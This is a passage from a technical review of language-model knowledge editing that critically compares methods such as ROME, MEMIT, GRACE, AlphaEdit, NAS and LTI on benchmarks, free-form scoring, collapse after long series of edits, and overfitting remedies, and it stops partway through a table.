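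They also report that more capable models composed better. This holds for ROME and MEMIT, whose scores rise steadily across the table, but not for fine-tuning or MEND, which did worse on Llama 3.1 than on the much smaller Qwen1.5. Four models from three families are also too few to separate the effect of general ability from other differences. If the trend continues, much larger models should reason from edits even better, but the largest model in the study had only 9 billion parameters.

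Ye and colleagues did not test same-subject questions, such as when Microsoft was founded, in chat. There is less reason to expect chat to help with these, because answering them involves no intermediate step that uses the new fact. The model has to keep "Steve Jobs" out of its answer, and mentioning him first would not help it reach 1975. Chat may not improve reversal much either, since a model asked what Steve Jobs founded has no obvious reason to mention Microsoft.

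### Medical updates, from rewording to treatment advice

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark also tested on chat models, gives less encouraging results. It contains 6,196 findings that compare two cancer treatments. One finding is that the drug combination FULV is inferior to IFL for colon cancer when given after surgery. The researchers updated five models of 4 or 8 billion parameters in 48 weekly batches, using 283 findings published since the start of 2025.

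After each batch, they asked about every new finding in five ways:

- the update question, which asks whether treatment A is superior, inferior or no different to treatment B
- the same question reworded
- the same question with A and B swapped, so that "inferior" becomes "superior"
- an open comparison, in which the model summarises how A and B compare
- a treatment recommendation, in which the prompt gives only the disease and the clinical setting.

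The table shows the change in score relative to before the updates, in percentage points, averaged over the five models. GPT-4o judged the last two tasks. MEMOIR stores edits in a side memory, SEEKR fine-tunes LoRA weights while replaying some earlier updates, and BM25 retrieval searches a collection of medical abstracts by keyword.

| Method | Update question | Reworded | Swapped | Open comparison | Recommendation |
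|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | +20.8 | +11.6 | −5.2 | −59.4 | −18.5 |
| AlphaEdit | −10.3 | −16.9 | −17.7 | −58.8 | −21.2 |
| GRACE | +46.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| MEMOIR | +60.1 | +51.2 | +13.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| SEEKR | +64.3 | +50.9 | +27.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| BM25 retrieval | +11.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Correct evidence in the prompt | +59.6 | +53.2 | +16.1 | +19.7 | +33.6 |

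Each family of methods fails at a different point. The locate-then-edit methods learned little and badly damaged the open answers, largely because the edits were applied in a long series. GRACE learned the update question but lost nearly all of that gain when the wording changed. MEMOIR and the fine-tuning methods still worked when the question was reworded and kept part of their gain after the swap, but no method meaningfully improved the open comparisons or recommendations. Keyword search often missed the right evidence and found none of it for the recommendations, where the prompt doesn't name the treatments.

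The swapped question is the cleaner test of reversal mentioned above, because it names both treatments. About 43% of MedKIT's findings are "no difference", which stays the same after the swap, so a model that ignored the order of the treatments would score about 43%. Before the updates, the models averaged 40%. SEEKR raised the average to about 67%, so the models had learned something about direction but still often got it wrong. Giving them the correct evidence in the prompt helped less than SEEKR did, which suggests that small models have trouble with the swap whether the fact is in their weights or in the prompt.

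The open comparison doesn't require a second fact, although Thede and colleagues describe it as a test of composition. The prompt names the same two treatments, disease and outcome measure. Only the form of the answer changes, from one of three labels to a written summary. After SEEKR, the models picked the right label almost every time, but their summaries were no better than before. They seem to have learned which label to give to a question in that form, a broader version of the exact-question rule.

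The recommendation scores are harder to interpret. A reply that mentions neither treatment gets a neutral score, and a doctor could reasonably recommend a third treatment without contradicting the finding. Scores rose sharply when the prompt included the evidence, so improvement was possible, but that evidence also identified the two treatments to consider, which a weight update does not do.

MedKIT also used the models' chat format, so the format alone does not produce the results that Ye and colleagues found. The content of the edits may explain part of the difference. A model can reason further from "Steve Jobs" because many facts are associated with the name, but it cannot do so from "inferior" alone.

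That explanation does not cover a further test by Thede and colleagues, who applied four of the methods to WikiBigEdit, a collection of changing facts from Wikidata. For Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, MEMIT raised scores by 38.1 points on the edited facts and 22.8 points on paraphrases, but by 0.0 on multi-hop questions. Scores on neighbouring facts fell by only 1.9 points, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the lack of multi-hop improvement. In an earlier test, with one edit at a time and an AI judge scoring the answers, MEMIT had raised Llama 3.1's multi-hop score from 3.4 to 52.0.

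The two studies used different questions, different numbers of edits per model, and different scoring. The WikiBigEdit test checked for an exact match in the text. Repeating the WikiBigEdit questions after single edits, with full replies and the same judge, would show which of these differences matters. Until then, chat models' success at reasoning from edits is best treated as limited to single edits to simple facts.

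## Free-form answers and long series of edits

Weight edits look much more reliable under the usual scoring than when the model writes its own answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues tested methods that averaged about 96% under the usual scoring, but fewer than 40% of the edits led to a correct free-form answer. After 1,000 edits to the same model, the average fell to about 9%. Newer methods can handle much longer series of edits, although several still change many answers about neighbouring facts.

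### How the usual scoring hides errors

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, but the edited model writes "Marie Curie" when it generates its own answer. Teacher forcing hides this failure because the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step and checks only the next one.

| Step | Text the tester supplies | Model's next token | Correct token |
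|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question | Marie | Wilhelm |
| 2 | the question, then "Wilhelm" | Conrad | Conrad |
| 3 | the question, then "Wilhelm Conrad" | Röntgen | Röntgen |

Two of the three tokens match, so the edit scores 67%, even though the model's own answer contains no part of the right name.

An answer that begins wrongly cannot get full marks under teacher forcing. If the correct token is the most likely one at every step, a model that always writes its most likely token will produce the whole name unaided. But it can still go wrong after the name, for example by writing "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen and Marie Curie", which is false because Röntgen won alone. The usual scoring counts only as many tokens as the target contains, here three, so this answer gets 100%.

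Yang and colleagues found real cases of this kind. One edited model repeated Röntgen's name over and over. Another correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. A likely reason is that the loss used for an edit rewards the target's tokens but has no term for what follows them, unless the target includes an end marker.

### Free-form results on QAEdit

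Yang and colleagues built QAEdit from 19,249 questions: 3,610 from Natural Questions that people had typed into Google, 11,313 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question and wrote a paraphrase. The researchers then edited three models with six methods, one edit at a time. Each model had between 10,213 and 12,715 answers to correct.

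For the free-form test, they put a short instruction before the question and let the model write until it produced a full stop, a line break or an end marker. GPT-4o-mini judged the answer. Each cell below gives the percentage success rate on the edit prompt, first under the usual scoring and then in the free-form test. MEND did not work with Llama 3.

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
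|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 / 61.1 | 100.0 / 56.2 | 100.0 / 56.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 / 33.3 | 90.3 / 54.4 | – |
| ROME | 95.5 / 58.5 | 84.5 / 55.5 | 98.7 / 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 / 55.2 | 85.0 / 56.3 | 96.7 / 64.9 |
| GRACE | 98.3 / 1.2 | 99.1 / 1.8 | 99.9 / 1.8 |
| WISE | 99.8 / 21.6 | 97.9 / 2.4 | 91.0 / 12.1 |

The free-form average for Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5%. Excluding GRACE and WISE, which keep edits outside the original weights, raises the average to 52.0%.

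The harder questions in QAEdit explain little of the drop. The three models' average scores on free-form answers were also low on zsRE (43.8%) and CounterFact (55.7%), where the usual scoring again gave about 96%.

To separate the causes, the researchers changed how they scored Llama 3's answers to 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
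|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Replace teacher forcing with free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Replace token matching with a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For FT-M, ROME and MEMIT, the last change caused the largest drop in score, between 17 and 23 percentage points. Free generation lowered scores by 8 to 14 points. The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. Without the instruction, which seems to help the model stop, FT-M fell from 100% to 20.2% once the model could keep generating text. ROME's final score is also well below the 69.1% it reached on the full set, so the drops are only approximate.

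GRACE failed for a different reason. The instruction probably changed the input enough for GRACE to miss the stored edit. Yang and colleagues attribute its low scores mainly to text that the model added after a correct answer, but with the instruction in place, only 0.3% of its answers were correct even when the tester still cut them to the target's length. Nearly all of its 41.2% under teacher forcing was therefore credit for tokens that the tester had made easy to guess. The same probably applies to GRACE's 31.9% on zsRE paraphrases, mentioned at the start, which fell to 2.9% in the free-form test.

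The free-form test may be a little harsh, since a reader might accept a correct name followed by repetition. Low scores are also avoidable, since LocFT-BF achieved near-perfect efficacy on freely generated answers.

### A thousand edits in a row

Corrections to a working model would arrive over months, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another and tested them all at the end. The table shows the free-form results for Llama-2-7b-chat as percentages. The single-edit results cover more questions, so small differences between the first two columns mean little.

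| Method | Success, single edits | Success after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| MEND | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 58.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 55.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 1.2 | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 21.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 |

Average success across the three models was 9.3%. Yang and colleagues say this average excludes FT-M, but it matches their figures only if FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is about 3%. FT-M kept many of its edits but ruined most of the model's other answers.

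In a smaller test of this decline, the researchers used MEMIT to give Llama 3 five batches of 20 edits and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well initially but got much worse as more were added, and the later batches worked less well even when they were new. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in a single batch, but neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% on 1,000 edits to Llama 3 at any batch size.

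Interference between updates, the leakage from one key to another described earlier, explains part of this. Suppose each later edit shifts an earlier subject's output by 3% of the size of a typical edit. After 1,000 later edits, the total shift is about 95% of the size of a typical edit (3% × √1000) if the shifts point in unrelated directions, and 30 times its size if they all point the same way. AlphaEdit's projection limits this leakage, but only for the keys it protects.

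### Early findings on general ability and safety

The first large studies of this problem date from 2024. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited models up to 10,000 times and gave them standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the unedited Llama 2 7B scored 45.9%. With ROME, it scored 44.2% after 20 edits, 27.0% after 50 and 0.1% after 100. With MEMIT, it scored 44.3% after 100 edits and 0% after 500. Guessing would give about 25%, so a model that scores 0% has stopped producing valid answers. After 10,000 edits, the models returned empty text or random characters whatever the input, which the researchers call the muting effect.

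The basic finding has held up, but some of the comparisons are doubtful. Li, Liu and colleagues found that MEND left the MMLU score almost unchanged after 1,000 edits, whereas Yang and colleagues found that the chat version of the same model gave no correct answers after the same number of MEND edits. Li, Liu and colleagues set out to measure general ability rather than edit success, so a method that hardly changed the model would have looked harmless. They also report that larger models suffer less, but their results for the Pythia family don't support this. After ten ROME edits, the 1-billion-parameter model still scored 25.5% on MMLU, while the 12-billion-parameter model scored 2.6%.

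Their conclusion that a few dozen edits compromise safety is weaker still. It relies on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true answers over common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which here tested whether the model could recognise hateful text. With ROME, Llama 2's chat version fell from 30.2% on TruthfulQA to 25.0% after 50 edits, then rose to 29.7% after 100, when its MMLU score was 0.1%. TruthfulQA is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a wrecked model can score about as well as the original.

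The ToxiGen results have a similar problem. Many heavily edited models scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if some models labelled every text hateful and others labelled every text harmless. The unedited chat model scored 51.8%, so a model that gave every text the same label could score higher. Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. These scores are not good evidence that edits weaken safety training, although edits may well do so.

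Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, blamed the damage on weights that changed too much. They measured the relative change in each weight:

δ = |ΔW / W|

After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, δ exceeded 7.7% for a fifth of the entries in the update. After 15 edits, δ exceeded 7.7% for 72.8% of the entries. The researchers interpret this as overfitting to the edited facts, although large changes are not direct evidence of overfitting.

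The proposed remedy, RECT, keeps the changes that are largest relative to the original weight (the largest δ) and sets the rest of the update to zero. For example, a weight of 8 might keep a change of 0.8 (10%) but not one of 0.08 (1%). Keeping 40% of the entries preserved more than 94% of efficacy and paraphrase generalisation. It also protected GPT-2 XL's summarisation and question answering, but was less successful with sentiment classification.

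Gu and colleagues tested RECT's effect on general ability over only about 20 edits and left longer series to future work. RECT reduces the number of weights each edit changes, but it keeps the largest relative changes and does not limit how they accumulate. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied RECT to a series of 19,086 zsRE edits, and efficacy was zero on all three models tested.

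### Why the edited weights keep growing

The norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it measures the overall size of the weights. For a ROME update with C equal to the identity matrix, Liu, Zhu and colleagues show that

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

where n counts the edits, k is the edited key, and v_old and v_new are the values it retrieves before and after the edit. The two-dimensional example used earlier to explain ROME fits this. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) has a squared norm of 15. The edit replaces the value (3, 1), whose squared length is 10, with (1, 5), whose squared length is 26. The edited matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (5, 2), has a squared norm of 15 + 26 − 10 = 31.

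The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. This tends to happen because the search starts from the old value and adds a correction to it. A larger matrix also returns longer values, so the next search starts from a longer vector. In measurements by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, the squared lengths of both values rose roughly in line with ‖W‖², but the new value's rose faster. If the two slopes are s_new and s_old, and K is the average of 1/‖k‖², the expected squared norm follows

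‖Wₙ‖² ≈ [1 + K(s_new − s_old)] · ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + a constant

The bracket is greater than 1, so the norm grows exponentially. If the bracket were 1.001 and the constant zero, the norm would be 1.6 times its original size after 1,000 edits and about 150 times after 10,000. A model could therefore appear to work normally for a long time and then fail quickly.

Growth on this scale does occur. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that the norm rose from 105.5 to 20,946.7 over a long series of edits without protection. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025), Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and to about twice their original size with AlphaEdit.

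This harms the model because its final hidden state is the sum of the outputs of all its layers, so a few very long outputs can dominate it. In the unedited Llama 3, the MLP in layer 8 contributed about 1% of the total length of these outputs. After the 10,000 edits, it contributed 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. Under MEMIT, the five edited layers together contributed 85%, so the other layers had little effect on the sum.

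### Stopping the search early and limiting the norm

Gupta and colleagues found that editing makes a model unusually confident in the edited answer. The unedited Llama 3 assigned an average probability of 49% to the right answer on questions about known facts. After an edit, it assigned the target answer 75% with AlphaEdit, 77% with MEMIT and 99% with EMMET.

Their first correction stops the search for the value vector as soon as the edit target is the most probable answer in every context used in the search. This lowered AlphaEdit's average to 33% and MEMIT's to 41%, and shortened the time per edit by 39 to 76%, depending on the method and model. The second correction adds a penalty to MEMIT's objective:

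λₙ · ‖Ŵ − W₀‖²

where Ŵ is the edited matrix, W₀ the original one and λₙ the strength of the penalty. MEMIT can still compute the update directly, with one extra term in its formula. Gupta and colleagues call the combination ENCORE. The table shows results for Llama 3 after 10,000 CounterFact edits, in percent.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
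| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.5 |

These scores only compare two answers, so a model that produced pure noise would score about 50% in every column. MEMIT's row therefore means the model collapsed completely, not that the edits partly worked.

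Both corrections helped, and ENCORE kept the average on six general tests close to the unedited model's level throughout the series. The title's claim of no degradation does not extend to neighbouring facts. ENCORE's locality was 60.1%, while Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured 89.8% for Llama 3 on CounterFact before any edits. The gain varied by model. On GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT had not collapsed, ENCORE raised the combined score only from 74.2 to 74.6.

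Gupta and colleagues argue that norm growth is a shortcut that makes edits succeed by letting the edited layers override the others. But their results suggest that edits don't need it. Limiting the growth raised efficacy from 49.7% to 85.7%, so over a long series the growth destroys far more edits than it helps.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues control the value vector instead. Their method, Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), makes a few trial edits to the unedited model, records the typical length τ of the resulting value vectors, and rescales every later one to that length:

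v_new ← τ · v_new / ‖v_new‖

Matrices with larger norms can then no longer produce longer value vectors, which stops the feedback. But if the first edits already produce abnormally long vectors, as Ye and colleagues found with MEMIT's usual learning rate, NAS will preserve that length. It may therefore prevent collapse without fixing the overfitting that a single edit causes.

### How recent methods compare

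Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared NAS with other editors on nearly all of both standard datasets, making one edit at a time. The table gives efficacy, in percent, after 19,086 zsRE edits.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.1 | 34.8 | 27.2 |
| MEMIT | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 22.3 | 97.3 | 86.1 |
| RLEdit | 81.6 | 93.8 | 70.5 |
| NAS | 93.2 | 96.8 | 92.1 |

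Some editors now still work after long series of edits. AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 but did slightly better than NAS on Qwen2.5, which shows how much the model matters. NAS still had side effects. After 20,877 CounterFact edits, its locality on Llama 3 was 60.4%, almost the same as ENCORE's after half as many. On Qwen2.5, only 55.1% of paraphrases favoured the new answer after the same number of edits as on Llama 3. The researchers were testing their own method, and they used the standard scoring, so free-form answers might be worse.

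In *ALOE* (September 2026), Li, Xu and Xu scored exact matches instead and found another split between model families. They made between 839 and 1,301 edits to each model. Across their three datasets, MEMIT's efficacy was 5.6% to 16.2% on Llama 2 7B and 84.5% to 94.6% on Qwen3 8B. ROME also lost almost all efficacy on CounterFact with both Llama models but stayed near 98% on Qwen3.

ROME did not collapse on Qwen3, but at most 20% of the answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same. MEND preserved fewer than 1% of them, so it collapsed on Qwen3 too, although the paper's discussion suggests otherwise. AlphaEdit did not collapse on Llama 3.1, where its efficacy was at least 98%, but it preserved only 33 to 58% of the answers to unrelated prompts.

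The paper does not explain why Qwen3 is more resistant. It may just collapse later, since MEMIT scored zero on the related Qwen2.5 after the much longer series of edits in the NAS comparison.

Li, Xu and Xu's method, ALOE, had efficacy of at least 95.5% and locality of at least 98.1% on every model and dataset. It gives each edit a learned gate inside one MLP layer that controls whether the edit applies to the current hidden state. The comparison favours ALOE in one way, because ALOE fits all the edits in a dataset together, while ROME has to make them one by one. The other editors also used published settings where available, and settings chosen for short series of edits may work poorly on long ones.

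ALOE's edits are also brittle. Only 21.7 to 47.2% of paraphrases produced the new answer. In a sample of CounterFact edits to Llama 3.1, the gate opened to an average of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the original requests, but only 0.057 for their paraphrases, so most paraphrases never activated the edit.

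## Methods for reducing overfitting

Remedies for overfitting change the size of the update, the data used to make it, the training objective, or where the edit is stored. Most of them prevent only some of the wrong rules that a model can learn from an edit, so whether a remedy helps depends on which wrong rule the editing method tends to produce.

### Limiting the size of the update

The simplest remedy keeps every weight within a distance ε of its original value:

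|θ′ᵢ − θᵢ| ≤ ε for every weight i

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models with different values of the limit ε and tested them on EVOKE. Loosening the limit made edits succeed more often on both edit prompts and paraphrases, but it also increased overfitting. Limits loose enough to give a satisfactory paraphrase score led to severe overfitting. GPT-2 XL fine-tuned with the limit rated the new answer more probable than the old one on 45.6% of paraphrases and passed 70.1% of same-relation questions. Without the limit, the figures were 85.9% and 40.8%.

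This trade-off is unsurprising because ε restricts good changes, such as linking Steve Jobs to Microsoft's founding, as well as bad ones, such as linking him to every founder question. A lower learning rate, described earlier, also keeps MEMIT's changes small but seems to avoid much of the trade-off. RECT and the norm controls in the previous section mainly address damage that builds up over many edits.

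Zhang and colleagues also tried spreading MEMIT's update over more layers. Overfitting tended to fall, and the paraphrase score dropped slightly. But they held the number of layers times the clamp factor constant, so adding layers also tightened the limit on how much the edit could change the subject's state. If they began from MEMIT's usual GPT-J settings of six layers and a factor of 0.75, the factor would have been 1.5 with three layers and 4.5 with one. The tighter limit alone could explain the reduced overfitting.

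### Adding paraphrases or other facts

Zhang and colleagues found that overfitting hardly changed when they varied the number of edits that MEMIT made together. The paraphrase score and most of the overfit scores got slightly worse as the batches grew. They think this is because the facts in a batch are independent, so each fact still has very few examples however large the batch is.

Batches may also do little to reduce overfitting in MEMIT because it searches for each fact's value vector separately and combines the facts only when it computes the weight update. The other edits in the batch therefore don't affect this search, which can still choose a vector that makes "Steve Jobs" more likely in every context. Fine-tuning might benefit more from batches because it can train on the edits jointly.

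Data augmentation adds examples about the edited fact. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each edit and ten statements of other facts about the same subject, then check them. MEMIT normally computes its value vector from the edit prompt and five versions of it with random openings. In one experiment, the researchers replaced those five versions with paraphrases. In another, they kept them and added five of the other facts.

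The paraphrases improved the paraphrase score and made every overfit score worse. The other facts improved all four overfit scores.

The four rules for the Microsoft edit explain the difference. Suppose the added example is "Microsoft was established by", with the answer Steve Jobs. The exact-question rule doesn't produce this answer, but the any-mention rule does. A vector that raises the probability of "Steve Jobs" after every mention of Microsoft fits the paraphrases as well as it fits the original prompt, so adding paraphrases doesn't steer the search away from that vector.

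Now suppose the added example is "Microsoft is headquartered in", with the answer Redmond. The any-mention rule gets this wrong, so the search has to find a vector that produces Steve Jobs for one prompt and Redmond for the other. The two prompts share a key at the edited layer, so only the value vector can separate them, and the added example acts on that vector.

MEMIT already scored 95% on paraphrased questions with GPT-J, so adding more paraphrases could improve its score only slightly. They could help more with methods such as LocFT-BF, which tend to change the model's answer only for the exact question used in the edit.

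Part of the gain from the other facts came from practice on the test format, because the researchers wrote these statements to match the same-subject test prompts. The gains on multi-hop questions and on questions about other subjects are better evidence. The added facts must also remain true after the edit, but an edit that moves a musician's origin from London to Philadelphia might change his nationality. Each edit needs its own statements, so 10,000 edits with ten statements each would require 100,000.

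### Learn the Inference

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the training objective and needs no added facts. It builds on the finding that models often reason better from a fact in the prompt than from one edited into the weights. Their method, Learn the Inference (LTI), takes the unedited model reading the new fact as a pattern for the edited model to imitate. With ROME, it works as follows for the Microsoft edit:

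1. Run the unedited model on "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs", followed by the edit prompt. Record its hidden state at "Microsoft" in the edit prompt, in a layer above the one to edit, and its probabilities for the next token.
2. Run the model on the edit prompt alone, with a trial vector h added to the edited layer's output at "Microsoft".
3. Adjust h by gradient descent until the second run resembles the first and produces the edit target.
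4. Use the resulting value vector in ROME's ordinary formula for the weight update.

The loss in step 3 has three terms:

L = λ · L_subject + β · L_output + α · L_new

- L_subject is the KL divergence between the two runs' states at "Microsoft", treated as probability distributions. The comparison takes place in layer 15 of GPT-J and Llama 2 and layer 30 of GPT-2 XL.
- L_output is the KL divergence between the two runs' next-token probabilities.
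- L_new is the first term of ROME's own loss, which rewards the edit target.

L_new keeps falling as the probability of "Steve Jobs" approaches 100%, and L_output counteracts this. If the unedited model gives "Steve Jobs" a probability of 70% after reading the new fact, L_output is smallest at 70% and grows as the edit pushes the probability higher. OVERTONE's softer targets serve a similar purpose in fine-tuning. L_subject works against the any-mention rule, because a model that has only read a sentence about Microsoft's founder presumably still represents Microsoft as a company based in Redmond. But LTI never tests a question about the headquarters, so it excludes that rule only indirectly.

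The table shows scores without and with LTI, in percent, where higher is better. The three columns after the paraphrase score give the share of questions on which the right answer was more probable than the edit target.

| Model and method | Paraphrase | Same subject | Multi-hop | Same relation, after the edited fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.3 / 92.1 | 21.8 / 30.8 | 46.1 / 65.9 | 15.2 / 28.2 |
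| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 92.7 / 90.2 | 26.0 / 38.2 | 57.1 / 72.0 | 20.6 / 26.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.3 / 96.3 | 6.8 / 28.4 | 34.9 / 69.8 | 32.6 / 49.7 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 95.2 / 91.0 | 17.7 / 29.9 | 50.5 / 61.4 | 39.3 / 48.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 93.6 / 89.4 | 45.6 / 57.4 | 64.0 / 70.3 | 46.7 / 53.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 96.8 / 91.7 | 23.4 / 47.6 | 48.2 / 67.5 | 25.4 / 36.8 |

LTI reduced overfitting in every case and hardly changed efficacy, but it lowered scores on paraphrases by 3 to 5 points. Much of the overfitting remained. The unedited models passed 80 to 97% of the same-subject questions, and no edited model reached 60%, even with LTI.

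The multi-hop gains came from making the edit target less likely. The right answer's average probability also fell slightly in all six cases. For ROME on GPT-J, LTI cut the edit target's probability from 41% to 11%. By the crowding-out formula given earlier, that change alone would have raised the right answer's probability from 18% to roughly 27%, but it ended at 17%. LTI therefore probably also weakened the inference from the new fact. The old answer regained a little probability too. The paper reports that scores against the old answer improved, but its tables show drops of 3 to 7 points.

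Most of the benefit depends on L_output. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from ROME with LTI, overfitting returned to about the level of plain ROME. Removing L_subject had a smaller effect, and the choice of layer for that comparison made little difference. The full method also overfitted less than ROME with added data on all four overfit tests.

LTI copies how a model responds after reading the new fact, so it is limited when that model still gives its old answer or repeats the new name too readily. The method also needs a fact with a clear subject, relation and object. Its advantage over plain MEMIT partly reflects a poor baseline, since lowering the learning rate alone later did better.

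### Training an editor on harder questions

A learned editor can learn a better inductive bias if its training includes the questions on which edits usually fail. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, trained such an editor, IBKE, on more than 200,000 examples from UniEdit. Their tests cover rephrasings, aliases, reversed relations, multi-hop questions, and unrelated questions whose answers should not change.

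IBKE starts from the fine-tuning gradient, as MEND does, but compresses it before using it. The idea comes from the information bottleneck, a principle that looks for a representation Z of an input X that maximises

I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

where Y is what the representation should predict. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards Z for keeping what helps to predict Y, and the second penalises it for keeping anything else. In an edit, the exact wording of the request is largely surplus detail, so discarding it should work against the exact-question rule. IBKE squeezes the gradient into ten vectors and uses them to adjust the update and to set its strength separately for each token of the edit.

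The next table gives the percentage of target tokens that GPT-J predicted correctly on questions that an edit should affect. The researchers trained MEND and IBKE on UniEdit. For the last two rows, they added 512 training examples from each of the other three datasets.

| Method | UniEdit | zsRE | CounterFact | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 32.6 | 29.9 | 2.6 | 26.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.8 | 98.8 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
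| ROME | 64.7 | 97.8 | 83.8 | 24.8 |
| MEND | 68.0 | 96.3 | 41.9 | 47.2 |
| IBKE | 95.9 | 98.8 | 58.3 | 56.3 |
| MEND, extra examples | 66.5 | 98.8 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| IBKE, extra examples | 94.9 | 99.4 | 85.3 | 95.1 |

IBKE was far ahead on UniEdit, the dataset it trained on. Among the datasets it had not trained on, it did well only on zsRE, where nearly every method did well. Plain fine-tuning beat it on both CounterFact and MQuAKE. The 512 extra examples then raised its MQuAKE score by 39 points. Those examples were separate from the test items, but they trained the editor on the same kind of question, so the last row no longer measures how well IBKE handles unfamiliar edits.

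Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to training on real facts, since false claims need a stronger edit to override what the model has already learned. If they are right, the problem matters less to someone who only wants to make true corrections. The compression contributes less than the training data. In a test that trained IBKE on one subject area at a time, the compression improved generalisation by a few points.

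The scoring was lenient because a token counted as correct if it was among the model's five most likely predictions. A model that still preferred "Bill" to "Steve" could therefore receive a perfect score. Each IBKE or MEND training run took three to seven days on one or two graphics processors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that IBKE's updates have a relatively high rank, which may interfere with the original weights.

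### Training the model to use a supplied fact

CoT2Edit, from *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, is a hybrid method that trains a general skill into the model's weights once, then stores each edit as text in a database. A search program finds the stored fact most similar to the user's question and adds it to the prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

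CoT2Edit's training begins with about 2,000 worked examples, built from MQuAKE and a version of it that states the facts in ordinary prose. Reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 generated examples then rewards correct answers in the required format. With CoT2Edit, Llama 3 8B answered 92.0% of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 78.7% for the best of nine other methods.

The paper describes its benchmarks as previously unseen, but MQuAKE supplied both training and test items. The researchers took them from different parts of the dataset and removed overlapping facts, so the test measures whether the skill carries over to new facts, not to a new kind of question. The sentiment test mentioned earlier is more independent, although the researchers wrote a special prompt for it telling the model to follow the edited sentiment.

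CoT2Edit also changed answers it should have left alone. On zsRE, the trained Llama 3 preserved 73.1% of unrelated answers, while the same system without the training preserved all of them. The training examples seem to always pair a question with a fact that helps answer it, which may have taught the model to use any fact it receives. Adding examples with irrelevant facts might correct this, just as same-subject facts help MEMIT.

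### Matching questions to stored edits

Methods that keep edits outside the weights must match each question to the right edit, and GRACE does this by comparing hidden states. For each edit, it stores the model's hidden state on the edit prompt at one layer, together with a replacement output that leads to the new answer. For each new question, GRACE finds the stored state nearest to the question's hidden state. If the two are close enough, GRACE substitutes the stored output. Otherwise, the model runs as usual.

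A rephrased question usually produces a state outside that distance, so GRACE in effect follows the exact-question rule. A greater distance would catch more paraphrases but also more unrelated questions.

In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. An AI judge counted an edit as successful only if the answer was right and the model's reasoning relied on the new fact. All figures are percentages.

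| Method | Original question | Reworded question | New photo of the same thing | Unrelated image questions unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 78.4 | 80.6 | 79.8 | 44.3 |
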